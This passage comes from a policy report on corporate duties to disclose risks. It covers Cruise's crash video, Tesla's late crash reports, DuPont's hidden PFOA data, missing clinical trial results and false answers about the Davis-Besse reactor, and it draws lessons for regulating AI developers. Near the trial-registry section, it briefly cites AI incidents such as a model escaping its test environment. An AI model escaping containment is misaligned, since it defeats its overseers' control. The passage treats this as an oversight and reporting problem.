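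The suspension worked partly like a penalty default. It had no end date, and Cruise had to satisfy the DMV that it had fixed the problems before it could carry passengers without a driver again. The DMV let Cruise keep its permit for testing with a safety driver, so the company could continue working on them.

It is harder to say how much Cruise lost by being dishonest, because the DMV also objected to the driving and might have suspended an honest company's permits too. The DMV acted 11 days after it received the full video. If it had seen the video on 3 October and taken just as long, it would have suspended the permits on about 14 October. On that assumption, the omission gained Cruise ten days of driverless service. A regulator that wants companies to be honest would have to treat honest ones noticeably better, for instance by lifting their suspensions sooner.

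Cruise had little chance of keeping this secret, because the crash injured someone on a public street, the car recorded it, and three regulators were asking questions. The DMV found out from another agency. A problem found in a private test would be much easier to hide.

### Tesla's late reports

NHTSA's next major dispute over the order began in August 2025, when it opened an audit of Tesla because the company had reported many crashes months after they happened (NHTSA, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). Tesla blamed the delays on a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed (Claims Journal, 2025).

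NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter sent in September, lists more than 120 reports with possible delays. The agency asked Tesla when it first had notice of each crash, why the report took so long, and which system failures had contributed. It also asked about crashes that customers had described in complaints or warranty claims but Tesla might never have reported. Tesla had until 6 November 2025 to answer.

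The potential fines are much larger than in the Cruise case because there are so many reports. If 120 reports were each 90 days late, the daily fines would add up to about $300 million, but the cap for a related series of violations, now about $139 million, would limit the total.

But a report is late only if Tesla had notice of the crash and then missed the deadline. The order defines notice to include "vehicle reports", so crash data that reached Tesla's servers should count even if nobody looked at it, while data that never left the car probably would not. NHTSA seems to have had this distinction in mind, since it asked about both faulty communication modules and outages in Tesla's databases.

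The order does little to make companies look for crashes. It requires a company to report the crashes it learns about, but not to build cars that transmit crash data. NHTSA also says a company need not seek more details after its first report, although it must pass on any new information it receives.

### Why crash counts need mileage

Poor data collection also makes the published numbers misleading. heise online's *US authority investigates* reported in 2025 that Tesla accounted for 2,308 of about 2,600 reported driver-assistance crashes. That does not show that Tesla's system is more dangerous than its rivals', because Tesla has the largest fleet of such cars in the United States.

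The number of crashes a company reports is roughly its mileage times its crash rate times the share of crashes it reports. In an invented example, company A drives 50 million miles and company B drives 10 million.

| | Company A | Company B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miles driven | 50 million | 10 million |
| Actual crashes | 100 | 60 |
| Share of crashes reported | 100% | 50% |
| Reported crashes | 100 | 30 |
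| Reported crashes per million miles | 2 | 3 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 2 | 6 |

Company A looks more than three times as bad as company B on the raw count. Adjusting for mileage reverses the ranking, but the adjusted rate still omits half of company B's crashes. A regulator needs the mileage and some check on how many crashes each company misses. Comparing AI developers' incident reports would likewise require knowing how much their agents ran and how closely each company watched them.

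NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page where the agency publishes the data, warns that the crash counts are not adjusted for fleet size or distance traveled, because companies do not have to report either. It also warns that automated driving systems usually record and transmit a lot of data, while the maker of a privately owned car with driver assistance may learn of a crash only if the owner gets in touch. The page adds that several reports can describe the same crash, and that companies have sometimes put a system in the wrong category.

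Even accurate rates can mislead if one company drives mainly on motorways and another in crowded city centres. Comparisons over time can also mislead because the 2025 amendment changed which crashes count. A fall in reported crashes after June 2025 could result from the new rules rather than safer cars.

The 2024 settlement required Cruise to report to NHTSA every 90 days how many vehicles it ran and how many miles they drove in each postal area. Cruise also had to report software updates, known traffic violations and progress against its own safety benchmarks. NHTSA could reasonably ask every robotaxi operator for the mileage figures, since operators run their own fleets and should know how far their cars travel. Makers of driver-assistance systems would find mileage harder to report, because they would need to know how many miles customers drove with the system switched on.

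The missing figures matter more now that the government is moving from reports to safety rules. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) says the Trump administration is developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, five years after the first reporting order. Officials can use the crash reports to decide which mistakes the rules should cover, but without mileage figures they will struggle to tell whether the rules have made those mistakes rarer.

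## DuPont's unreported data on PFOA and the duty to report chemical risks

The Cruise crash happened on a public street, so regulators could learn about it from other people, but the harm from a chemical can stay invisible for decades unless someone tests for it. In 1981 DuPont found PFOA, a chemical it used in making Teflon, in umbilical cord blood from a worker's baby. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) learned of this in 2001 from a lawyer who was suing the company.

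A reporting duty already existed under Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, which became law in 1976. A company that makes, processes or distributes chemicals must tell EPA immediately if it obtains information that gives it good reason to think a chemical seriously threatens people's health or the environment, unless it knows that EPA already has the information. In practice, companies get 30 days, according to EHS Daily Advisor's *Why Is There So Much Confusion About TSCA 8(e) Reporting* (2015).

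EPA tells companies that section 8(e) does not require them to search for information. It also says that a company should know what a prudent person in its position would know, and that "negligence or intentional avoidance" is no excuse. A manager therefore can't escape the duty to report by refusing to open a laboratory report, but a company that never ordered the study probably can, because there is no result to know.

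The duty to test, in section 4 of the same act, applies only when EPA imposes it. For decades, EPA usually had to show first that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk. This took more than a "mere hunch" but less than proof, according to *Chemical Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA*, Environmental Law Reporter's summary of a court ruling. EPA therefore needed some evidence of danger before it could require testing, and the companies held much of that evidence. Congress relaxed this requirement in 2016.

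### What DuPont knew

The main record of the case is Nakayama's *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order to Resolve DuPont's Alleged Failure* (2005), a memo by EPA's head of enforcement with the agency's complaint attached. DuPont had used PFOA at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia since 1951.

| Date | What DuPont learned or did |
| --- | --- |
| March 1981 | 3M, which supplies the PFOA, warns DuPont of apparent eye defects in young rats (later studies do not reproduce them) |
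| Spring 1981 | DuPont tests pregnant workers and finds 78 parts per billion (ppb) in one woman's blood and 55 ppb in the cord blood |
| March 1982 | DuPont tells EPA that PFOA crosses the placenta in rats, but leaves out the human result |
| 1984 | DuPont finds PFOA in drinking water in Lubeck, West Virginia, and Little Hocking, Ohio |
| 1987 to 1991 | Seven of eight tap-water samples from homes and businesses contain 1.4 to 3.9 ppb |
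| June 1991 | DuPont sets its own guideline for drinking water at 1 ppb |
| June 1997 | EPA has asked for "known toxicological information", and DuPont's answer omits the 1981 blood data |

EPA had only animal data on whether PFOA passed from mother to fetus, so it considered the cord-blood result highly significant. The campaign group EWG (2003) adds that DuPont's records listed serious birth defects in two of seven babies born to workers. Seven births are far too few to show that PFOA was the cause, but a regulator who knew about them could have asked for a larger study.

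In January 2000 a DuPont lawyer wrote to General Electric's plastics business that DuPont had considered whether to report the contaminated water and decided that it had no duty to do so. One of her reasons was that DuPont had told EPA's waste programme in 1990 that Lubeck's public wells contained PFOA. EPA objected that this notice made the leak sound like an old problem that DuPont was solving by buying the wells. DuPont had not told EPA how much PFOA was in people's tap water. In June 1991 DuPont had also found 2.4 ppb of PFOA in one of the replacement wells, 2.7 miles from the plant.

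DuPont's omission in 1997 is a warning for AI regulators who plan to rely on broad questions, which the European Commission can ask. EPA asked a broad question that clearly covered the blood data, received an incomplete answer, and did not notice. It confirmed the omission only in 2004, when it checked its files against documents it had received from someone else.

### How the data reached EPA

DuPont gave the blood data to opposing lawyers in September 2000, in a lawsuit over pollution from the plant. One of them, Robert Bilott, sent copies to EPA in March 2001.

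A lawsuit over harm therefore uncovered what the reporting duty had not. People who sue a company can usually demand its internal documents and have a strong reason to read them closely. A government that replaced ordinary accident liability with reporting duties would lose this check on the reports. California's SB 53 avoids that mistake by leaving accident liability in place. But a lawsuit needs someone with a claim, and nobody in the water-plant example has a claim for harm because nobody has been hurt.

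EPA began a priority review of PFOA in 2002. It filed its first complaint about the missing reports in July 2004, more than three years after Bilott's letter and 15 months after EWG publicly asked for an investigation.

### Why the penalty was $10.25 million

The case grew to eight alleged violations, seven of them under section 8(e). In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. EPA (2005) called the penalty the largest it had ever obtained in an administrative case. DuPont admitted no liability and said it had interpreted the reporting rule differently, according to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades*.

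The theoretical maximum was much higher. The law allowed a penalty of $25,000 for each day of silence, rising to $27,500 in 1997. DuPont had withheld the cord-blood result for 7,204 days, which comes to about $184 million for that violation alone. Nakayama explains that EPA settled for less because a judge might have accepted some of DuPont's defences. (The fourth figure below combines two of his.)

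| What the judge might have decided about the cord-blood data | Largest penalty |
| --- | --- |
| EPA is right on every point | $183.8 million |
| EPA can penalize only the five years before its complaint | $16.6 million |
| The silence did not directly disrupt EPA's work, so its penalty policy divides the daily rate by 30 | $6.1 million |
| Both limits apply | About $0.55 million |
| The five-year limit bars the claim entirely | Nothing |

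Given those odds, the settlement looks reasonable. EPA had never persuaded a judge to impose the full daily rate under section 8(e), and DuPont planned to argue that the human data only confirmed what it had reported about rats. A later case suggests that EPA did risk losing. In 2015 its own appeals board threw out a penalty of about $2.6 million against another company, Elementis, over an unreported study of workers' health (Bell, 2015, *Environmental Appeals Board Issues Major Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) 8(e) Decision*).

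The penalty was a weak deterrent, though. Spread over the time DuPont withheld the cord-blood result, it comes to about $1,400 a day, or $520,000 a year. Even a company certain of being caught would profit from withholding a result if doing so was worth more than that. EPA decided not to add anything to recover DuPont's gains, because its usual method put the economic benefit of not reporting far below the penalty. That method presumably counts the money a company saves by not preparing a report, and is very unlikely to have counted the value of using PFOA for 20 years without the regulator asking about pregnant workers.

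Two of DuPont's defences point to drafting mistakes that AI laws could avoid. If the time limit for bringing a case starts when a company first fails to report, the company can escape a case by hiding the information until the limit expires. A reporting law should state that the violation continues until the regulator has the information, and that the time limit starts only then.

The other problem came from an amnesty that EPA offered in 1991. Companies could search their files for unreported risks and settle past violations for a total of no more than $1 million each. DuPont joined and settled in 1996. It later argued that the programme had waived enforcement for all reports of environmental contamination, including the tap-water results it had never handed over. The judge wrote that she had "great difficulty making sense" of the paperwork, and EPA agreed to count penalties for the water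 results only from 1992 to 1996. An amnesty should protect a company only for the information it discloses.

### What the penalty and the lawsuits achieved

The people who had drunk the water obtained two settlements that together come to about 76 times EPA's penalty. DuPont settled their class action for at least $107.6 million, according to Inside Justice's *Record EPA Penalty Calls for Action, Not Celebration*. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, which had taken over the plant two years earlier, agreed to pay about $671 million to settle some 3,550 claims of illness.

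In the class action, DuPont also agreed to pay for a study of the affected communities by independent scientists. In 2011 and 2012, the scientists reported probable links between PFOA and six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. The lawsuit thus led to the research that EPA had not ordered under section 4, but decades late, when money could not reverse the exposure that had already occurred.

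EPA's case had smaller but useful effects. Nakayama reports that other companies began sending in significantly more risk information after the 2004 complaint. According to EWG's *EPA PFAS Timeline*, 3M handed over hundreds of secret documents in 2006 and paid just over $1.5 million in penalties. DuPont's record was less encouraging. It had already settled three reporting cases under the same act before 2005, and in 2010 it signed another consent agreement with EPA, with a list of studies it now classed as reportable.

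DuPont's largest environmental project was $5 million of research into whether nine of its products break down into PFOA. According to EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements*, the tests were harder than expected. In 2013, after repeated attempts, DuPont spent the remaining $1.5 million on instruments for two universities instead.

Getting the information did not immediately make people safer. Under a 2002 agreement with EPA, DuPont had to supply clean water near the plant only where PFOA exceeded 150 ppb, a level set by a team working under a state order. That was 150 times DuPont's own 1991 guideline, which EPA had already seen in Bilott's documents. EPA cut the level to 0.5 ppb in 2006, 0.4 ppb in 2009 and 0.07 ppb in 2017, as the science developed. EPA says information from the reporting case contributed to its orders. According to EWG, EPA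 also negotiated a voluntary agreement with DuPont, 3M and others in 2006 to phase out PFOA.

Pollution rules eventually led to a larger federal case. In June 2026, federal and West Virginia officials announced a $450 million settlement with Chemours over unauthorized discharges, permit breaches and other violations. *EPA Announces $450 Million Settlement with PFAS Manufacturer* (Bergeson, Hutton and Schmit, 2026) reports that most of the money would pay for clean drinking water, treatment systems and compliance work. The civil penalty is $22.5 million, which EPA based on Chemours's ability to pay. This penalty for breaking conduct standards is only about twice what DuPont paid for failing to report its data, but the agreement also requires Chemours to reduce the pollution.

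### Wagner's argument that the law rewards ignorance

DuPont looked for evidence of PFOA's risks and hid what it found. Wagner (2004), a law professor at the University of Texas, argues in *Commons Ignorance* that many companies find it safer not to look for such evidence. Her article on environmental law appeared a few months before EPA filed its complaint.

Part of her argument is that the market gives companies little reason to study safety. The research is expensive and often inconclusive, and customers are unlikely to believe a company that says its own product is safe. A study that finds no cancer in rats also leaves many other harms untested, while one that does find cancer immediately makes the product harder to sell.

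The law gives companies further reason not to test their products. People who sue over a toxic product generally have to prove that it caused their illness, and the company's own research may be the best evidence they can get. EPA has to justify its rules, so it tends to regulate the chemicals that scientists have studied most. A duty to report bad results makes research riskier still, because the company must give EPA the evidence for stricter rules. A company can avoid these risks by not testing. The formal model of testing incentives discussed earlier gives a similar result.

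Wagner's strongest example is toxic shock syndrome, a dangerous illness linked to tampons. Between 1975 and 1980, Johnson & Johnson received about 150 of the more serious complaints from users. A court later found that the company had run no studies before the trial on whether tampons were related to vaginal infection. When the Centers for Disease Control investigated, its second study identified the cause within three to four weeks, which suggests that the answer was not especially hard to find in this case.

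However, ignorance does not always protect a company. Merrell Dow sold Bendectin, a morning sickness drug, after very little testing. Courts at first held the company liable for birth defects, partly because it had done so little research, although later evidence suggested that the drug caused few or none. Good studies could have helped the company defend itself.

The record of chemical testing fits Wagner's argument but does not fully prove it. By 1984, eight years after section 8(e) became law, about 80% of the potentially toxic substances in commerce had no toxicity tests. In the late 1990s, the industry's trade association estimated that a third of the chemicals made in the largest volumes lacked basic safety data. EPA put the share at about half, and an environmental group put it at 71%.

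These figures show that a duty to report did not fill the gaps. It may not have widened them, though, since many of the chemicals were on sale before 1976 and testing them all would have been expensive anyway. Pesticides offer a rough comparison, because a company must run a long list of tests before it can sell a new one. In 1984, 38% of pesticides had no toxicity data, less than half the share for other chemicals, even though many older pesticides had not yet gone through those tests. That suggests a duty to test helps, although scientists would probably have studied pesticides more closely anyway because they are made to kill living things.

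DuPont's behaviour fits the argument less easily, because it sampled blood and water while section 8(e) was in force. It may have wanted the results for its own decisions and expected EPA never to see them. If so, heavier fines for hiding results might lead other companies to stop sampling. The rise in reports after 2004 is good news, but it doesn't show whether companies also began to run fewer tests.

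Wagner proposes stronger duties to report and to test. Scientists and others who work with a manufacturer would have to report harmful effects they know about, even if they had signed a nondisclosure contract. Companies would have to run standardized tests at their own expense. Where regulators could not specify a test precisely, Wagner would use penalty defaults, which are legal presumptions of the worst about a product that hold until the company shows otherwise.

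### Europe's "no data, no market" rule

The European Union adopted a rule of this kind in 2006 in its chemicals law, REACH. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and submit safety data, and the amount of data required rises with the tonnage. Under an article titled "No data, no market", the company may not make the substance in the EU or sell it there without a registration.

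In Wagner's account, an American company could keep selling an untested chemical until EPA found enough evidence to demand a test. In Europe, REACH requires the company to produce the data first, at its own expense. The regulator can see when a company has not registered, so it does not have to discover a hidden study to know that something is wrong. REACH also bans the manufacture of unregistered chemicals. A similar ban would matter for AI, since a rule that applied only to sales would miss models that a developer uses internally.

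The weakness is the quality of the files. A company can avoid some tests by arguing that they are unnecessary or by using results from a similar chemical, and these arguments are not always sound. In 2018 Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment reported that about a third of the files it reviewed for chemicals made in the largest volumes did not meet the requirements. A company with a poor file can usually keep selling the chemical while the European Chemicals Agency asks for more information.

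At first the agency had to check only 5% of files in detail. If 1,000 of 3,000 files were deficient, a random check of 5% would find about 50 of them. The EU has since raised the minimum to 20%, which would find about 200. A similar rule for AI would need enough skilled staff to read the test results. Otherwise, developers would learn that they could get permission with a weak file.

Even a well-enforced REACH might not have revealed what DuPont hid. REACH's standard tests are mostly laboratory studies, whereas DuPont's most damaging results came from its workers' blood and its neighbours' tap water. A separate duty to report unexpected findings was still necessary, as it would be for the engineer who noticed the danger to water plants. But the EPA could penalize DuPont under section 8(e) only because DuPont had taken those samples. If DuPont had used PFOA for the same 50 years without testing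 anyone's blood or water, it would have had nothing to report.

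## Clinical trial results and fines that were not collected

The EPA could not see that DuPont's blood results were missing because it did not know the company had run the tests. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, rarely has this problem with clinical trials. Researchers must register most trials on a public website at the start, so anyone can see which results are missing. The FDA can seek fines of more than $10,000 a day for unreported results. By 2026 more than a fifth of the results due were still missing, and the FDA had never fined anyone for this.

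### Which trials must report, and when

Congress created the duty in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, but people disagreed for a decade about which trials it covered, until a rule that took effect in January 2017 settled most of these arguments. The rule covers trials that have some connection to the United States and give participants a drug, biological product or device regulated by the FDA. It exempts phase 1 trials (the earliest tests of a drug in people), small feasibility studies of devices, and purely observational studies. Most of the 500,000 or more studies on the website therefore fall outside the duty, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*.

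The duty usually falls on the trial's sponsor, the company or institution that starts and controls the trial, though the sponsor can pass the duty to the lead researcher. Whoever is responsible must register the trial on ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. They must then submit a summary of the results within a year of the "primary completion date", when researchers take the last measurement of the trial's main outcome. Sponsors can get more time in some cases, for example if the FDA has not yet approved the product.

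The duty to post trial results requires only disclosure, so a company whose drug fails can still comply by posting the failure. Suppose researchers run ten trials of a drug and three have good results. If the sponsors post only those three, doctors will think the drug worked in every trial.

Inflation adjustments had raised the maximum penalty to $14,724 per study per day by 2025, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*. At that rate, a year of penalties for a single trial would total about $5.4 million, more than five times California's maximum fine for an AI developer's violation of SB 53.

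According to FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov*, the web page where the agency lists its enforcement actions, a sponsor may face a fine if it does not correct a violation within 30 days of receiving a formal notice. A sponsor can therefore post results years late and probably pay nothing, as long as it posts them within 30 days of the notice. The industry groups that wanted 60 days to correct violations of SB 53 were asking for a similar arrangement.

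### How many results arrived

The best study of compliance is *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020). The Oxford researchers downloaded the whole registry, which held 316,342 trials on 16 September 2019, and used software to apply the rule's definitions to each trial. They excluded trials with permission to report late and trials whose public records did not clearly show that results were due, which left 4,209 trials.

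Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 of the 4,209 trials, or 40.9%. Including late submissions, they had submitted results for 2,686, or 63.8%. The other 1,523 trials had no submitted results. The share submitted on time had been flat since July 2018.

DeVito and colleagues estimated that, after adjusting for other differences between trials, a company's odds of reporting on time were about three times those of a sponsor outside industry and government, such as a university or hospital. The US government's own trials had the lowest rate, with 31.4% reported on time. But once a trial was overdue, a company was more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported. Academics who miss the deadline may mostly be disorganized, while companies that miss it may more often have a reason to withhold results, but the study did not test this.

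The published abstract says that poor compliance is "likely to reflect lack of enforcement by regulators". That is a reasonable guess, but the study can't confirm it because it had no comparison group of sponsors who faced real fines. Lack of enforcement also can't be the whole explanation, because sponsors with the most registered trials had about 17 times the odds of reporting compared with the smallest sponsors, although the FDA was fining neither group. Staff and experience probably matter a great deal.

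Results missing from the registry are sometimes available elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017, some of which the law did not cover. 46% had results in the registry, but 81% had reported results somewhere, often in a journal, within five years.

DeVito and colleagues cite two earlier counts, by Prayle and colleagues and by Anderson and colleagues, which included some trials that the law did not cover. *Strengthening the FDA’s Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements* (Ramachandran, Morten and Ross, 2021) gives estimates from after the Oxford study. The most recent figures come from an FDA press release (2026) and from an independent tracker that the campaign group TranspariMED cites in *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026).

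| Year | Source of the count | Reported on time | Reported at all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | Prayle and colleagues | Not given | 22% |
| 2015 | Anderson and colleagues | 13.4% | 38.3% |
| 2019 | DeVito and colleagues | 40.9% | 63.8% |
| 2021 | Ramachandran and colleagues | About 40% | Under 70% |
| 2026 | FDA | Not given | 70.4% |
| 2026 | Tracker cited by TranspariMED | Not given | 78.5% |

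Reporting has probably improved since 2019, without any fines. The size of the improvement is unclear because the counts use different definitions, and the law firm King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) notes that the FDA did not say which years its analysis covered. The share of trials with any reported results also tends to rise as trials age, since sponsors have had longer to post late results.

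Even for studies behind new drug approvals, the average time from completion to public results stayed above one year from 2016 to 2023, according to *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*.

### Warnings that worked and fines that never came

The FDA first sends a sponsor a letter, called a pre-notice, saying that it may be breaking the law. If that fails, the FDA can issue a formal notice of noncompliance and then seek a fine. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* gives the number of letters sent up to April 2026. Columbia Gorge News reported that month that none of them had led to a civil penalty.

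| Step | Number by April 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Pre-notices, since 2013 | 232 |
| Formal notices, since 2021 | 8 |
| Fines | 0 |

The pre-notices seem to work very well. Ramachandran and colleagues used public records requests to obtain the 58 that the FDA sent between 2013 and April 2021. All but one concerned missing results. According to FDAnews' *Study Says FDA Should Step Up Trial Reporting Enforcement*, 90% of recipients promptly supplied what the agency wanted. CenterWatch's *FDA should get far more aggressive about clinical trial reporting, study says* reports that the median time to post results was three weeks.

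This evidence is limited because there were only 58 letters, the FDA chose who received them, and nobody compared the recipients with similar sponsors who received no letter. Two of the three researchers also had ties to Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a group that campaigns for stricter enforcement. Still, sponsors who have ignored a deadline for months or years are unlikely to start posting within three weeks by coincidence, so the letters probably caused most of the responses. It is less certain that letters would work as well on thousands of sponsors once it was common knowledge that no fine ever followed.

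The FDA sent very few pre-notices, about 174 between April 2021 and April 2026, or 35 a year. If some 3,000 trials were overdue at any time, each had roughly a 1% chance of prompting a letter in a given year. The agency had been even less active before that. Ramachandran told RAPS (*FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov*) that the letters came in one wave in 2013 and 2014 and another from 2020, with a "huge gap in between".

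Cases could move slowly, as the first one to reach a formal notice shows. Acceleron Pharma finished a trial in June 2017, so its results would normally have been due in June 2018. The FDA sent a pre-notice in July 2020, which the company ignored, and a formal notice in April 2021. The FDA dates the response letter to December 2021. For the six notices with both dates on the agency's page, the response letter came between 108 and 304 days after the notice. The sponsors may have posted their results sooner, but if they took close to that long, the FDA let the 30 days pass without using its power to fine.

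On 30 March 2026 the FDA tried a less laborious approach, emailing more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack results and asking them to check whether they were complying. TranspariMED had suggested this approach and expects it to produce hundreds of missing results. Christopher Morten, one of Ramachandran's co-authors, worried that it would be "more symbolic than substantive". The FDA has not published how many recipients responded.

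The FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex Pharma, in October 2026, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026).

### Why the FDA has not fined anyone

In 2023 UAEM petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 pre-notices a year and to fine sponsors who ignored its formal notices. FDA (2024) refused both requests, mainly because it lacked the resources. Its staff have to check confidential files to confirm that the law covers a trial, because no software can do this reliably. To impose a fine, the agency must then gather evidence, arrange witnesses and prove its case, and the sponsor can ask for a hearing and appeal twice. The FDA would rather spend that effort on work with a more direct effect on public health.

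This is a good reason to be careful about fines, since a mistaken fine is serious. But it is a poor reason to send so few letters, because a mistaken warning takes a sponsor only an hour or two of checking its records. The Oxford researchers screened the whole registry with software and left out the doubtful cases. The FDA's 2026 email campaign used much the same approach, which the agency could have tried years earlier.

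The FDA also replied that more than 430 inspections had found few violations. That is hard to reconcile with a registry missing a third of its results. One possible explanation is that inspectors mostly visit experienced sponsors, who tend to report their results.

Unclear responsibility is another explanation. The FDA shares oversight with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, so each agency can leave the problem to the other. The law firm Mintz wrote in *FDA Ups the Ante and Sends First Notice of Noncompliance* (2021) that both agencies had barely enforced the requirements since 2007. In 2022 government auditors found that more than half of the NIH-funded trials they examined had broken the reporting rules, according to UAEM. The NIH has since sent its grantees more than 300 letters about possible violations. Only a comparison with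 a single regulator could show how much the shared oversight matters.

The FDA may also be reluctant to fine researchers. About half of the 4,209 trials in the Oxford study had sponsors outside industry, and the median trial had 57 participants. At the maximum rate, a doctor who ran a small study would owe about $440,000 a month. TranspariMED argues that academics seldom hide results deliberately but gain little from writing up a treatment that failed. However, the FDA did not mention any such reluctance in its reply to UAEM, and it has sent formal notices to two individual doctors. Reluctance to fine academics would also not explain why no company has paid a fine.

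A simpler explanation for the lack of fines is that the FDA has rarely had a suitable sponsor to fine. By December 2023 it had issued five formal notices, and it says all five cases were resolved. If every sponsor that receives a notice eventually complies, the failure is that so few sponsors had reason to expect one, not the lack of fines in itself.

DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019, but none were collected. The size of a statutory penalty matters little when nobody is checking compliance. Doubling the daily rate would still have brought in nothing, while a few more staff to send letters would probably have led sponsors to report hundreds of trial results.

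### How registration exposes silence

Missing trial results are easy to detect, although the earlier discussion of incentives treated the chance of detection as the main weakness of information duties. Sponsors must register a trial before they know how it will turn out, which creates a public record with a completion date and an empty space for the results. For example, the FDA did not need a whistleblower or a leaked document to notice that results appeared to be missing from Duchesnay's trial of its morning sickness drug in pregnant adolescents, as it told the company in a pre-notice.

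Outsiders can also check which trials are overdue. *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website from Oxford's Bennett Institute, lists them by sponsor and was still being updated in November 2026. A sponsor can't easily escape by keeping a sloppy record, because the law makes it responsible for the accuracy of its entries.

A registry can be used to spot missing results only if sponsors register their trials. In the California study, researchers had registered just 64% of the trials in advance.

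AI incidents, such as a model escaping from its test environment, are like those unregistered trials because nobody announces them in advance. A developer that doesn't report an incident therefore looks the same as one with nothing to report. To count unreported incidents, as California's lawsuit against OpenAI tries to do, outsiders need the developer's records or admissions.

A regulator could copy the trial registry for planned tests. A developer would register each major test for dangerous capabilities before running it, with a date by which the results were due. It could then no longer hide a bad result by claiming it had never run the test. Developers test their models constantly, so the rule would have to specify which tests must be registered. It would also have to require developers to run those tests, or they could avoid the register by testing less. Even then, the register would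 not have shown that a result was missing in the water-plant case, because the engineer made the discovery by chance while writing code.

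## The Davis-Besse reactor and false reports about a hidden hazard

A trial registry reveals missing reports but not false ones. In 2001 the operator of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio gave its regulator several false answers to questions about the reactor. At the time, acid was corroding the reactor's lid. When workers found the damage in March 2002, only a thin steel lining was holding back the pressurized water at that spot. The lining held and nobody was hurt, but the company still paid $33.45 million in penalties, about 84% of it for false or incomplete information.

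### How acid corroded the reactor's lid

FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC) ran the plant, which stands on the shore of Lake Erie. According to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), the reactor heated water to about 600°F at a pressure of about 2,000 pounds per square inch. The water contained boric acid, which absorbs neutrons and so helps control the reaction. A steel vessel with a domed lid, called the vessel head, held the water. Operators also controlled the reaction by raising and lowering rods through 69 tubes, called nozzles, in the head.

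Boric acid can corrode the head's carbon steel, which was about six inches thick, but not the stainless steel lining beneath it. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, explains that water leaking from a cracked nozzle normally turns to steam and leaves dry crystals that do little harm, but under some conditions it stays liquid and corrodes carbon steel quickly.

Engineers had known about this danger for decades. In 1993 the industry and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US nuclear plants, judged that someone would probably detect a nozzle leak before it badly corroded a vessel head, according to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, an NRC brochure. Davis-Besse's staff noticed the crystals but blamed leaking joints above the head, a familiar problem at the plant. From 1996 they left some of the crystals in place.

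In March 2002 workers removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the reactor head and found a cavity the size of a pineapple. The remaining lining was 0.24 to 0.38 inches thick, roughly a twentieth of the head's original thickness, according to a federal appeals court's opinion that NRC (2010) attached to a filing. GAO reports that the lining was not designed to hold pressure, and that it had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking.

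If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water. GAO thought the core would probably have melted and released radioactive material if the backup systems had also failed. NRC officials expected those systems to handle the loss of water, but David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, disputed this in an interview with Ideastream Public Media (2002). GAO called the incident the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

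### What the regulator asked and what the company answered

In spring 2001 the operator of a similar plant in South Carolina found cracks running around its nozzles. Such a crack could let the pressure shoot a nozzle out of the head. In August the NRC sent operators a bulletin asking what inspections they had done and what had obstructed those inspections. Operators of high-risk plants also had to either shut down and inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait.

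FENOC wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March 2002. The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2006) records that staff expected a January shutdown to last 45 days instead of 34 and to cost more, mainly because the company would have to buy replacement power. The bulletin could not close a plant, but the NRC drafted an order to close Davis-Besse if FENOC failed to justify the delay. The company therefore faced something close to a penalty default, which gave it equally strong reasons to supply information and to make that information look good.

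FENOC sent five letters that autumn arguing that its past inspections were good enough. It said that in 1996 its staff had inspected the entire head, or all but four nozzles. The engineer who did that inspection had estimated at the time that he could see only 50% to 60% of the head. For a later criminal trial, a government expert reviewed the inspection videos and counted the nozzles.

| Inspection | Nozzles FENOC said staff had viewed, out of 69 | Nozzles visible, according to the expert | Visible well enough to meet the NRC's standard |
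| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1996 | 65 | 51 | 28 |
| 1998 | 50 | 43 | 18 |
| 2000 | 45 | 23 | 5 |

The 1996 claim mattered most because FENOC's risk analysis depended on it. If the nozzles were sound in May 1996, no crack could be older than that. FENOC calculated that a crack would take at least seven and a half years to become dangerous, so the plant would be safe until about November 2003. But if staff had missed a two-year-old crack in 1996, the same calculation would give November 2001, and the plant should have closed at once.

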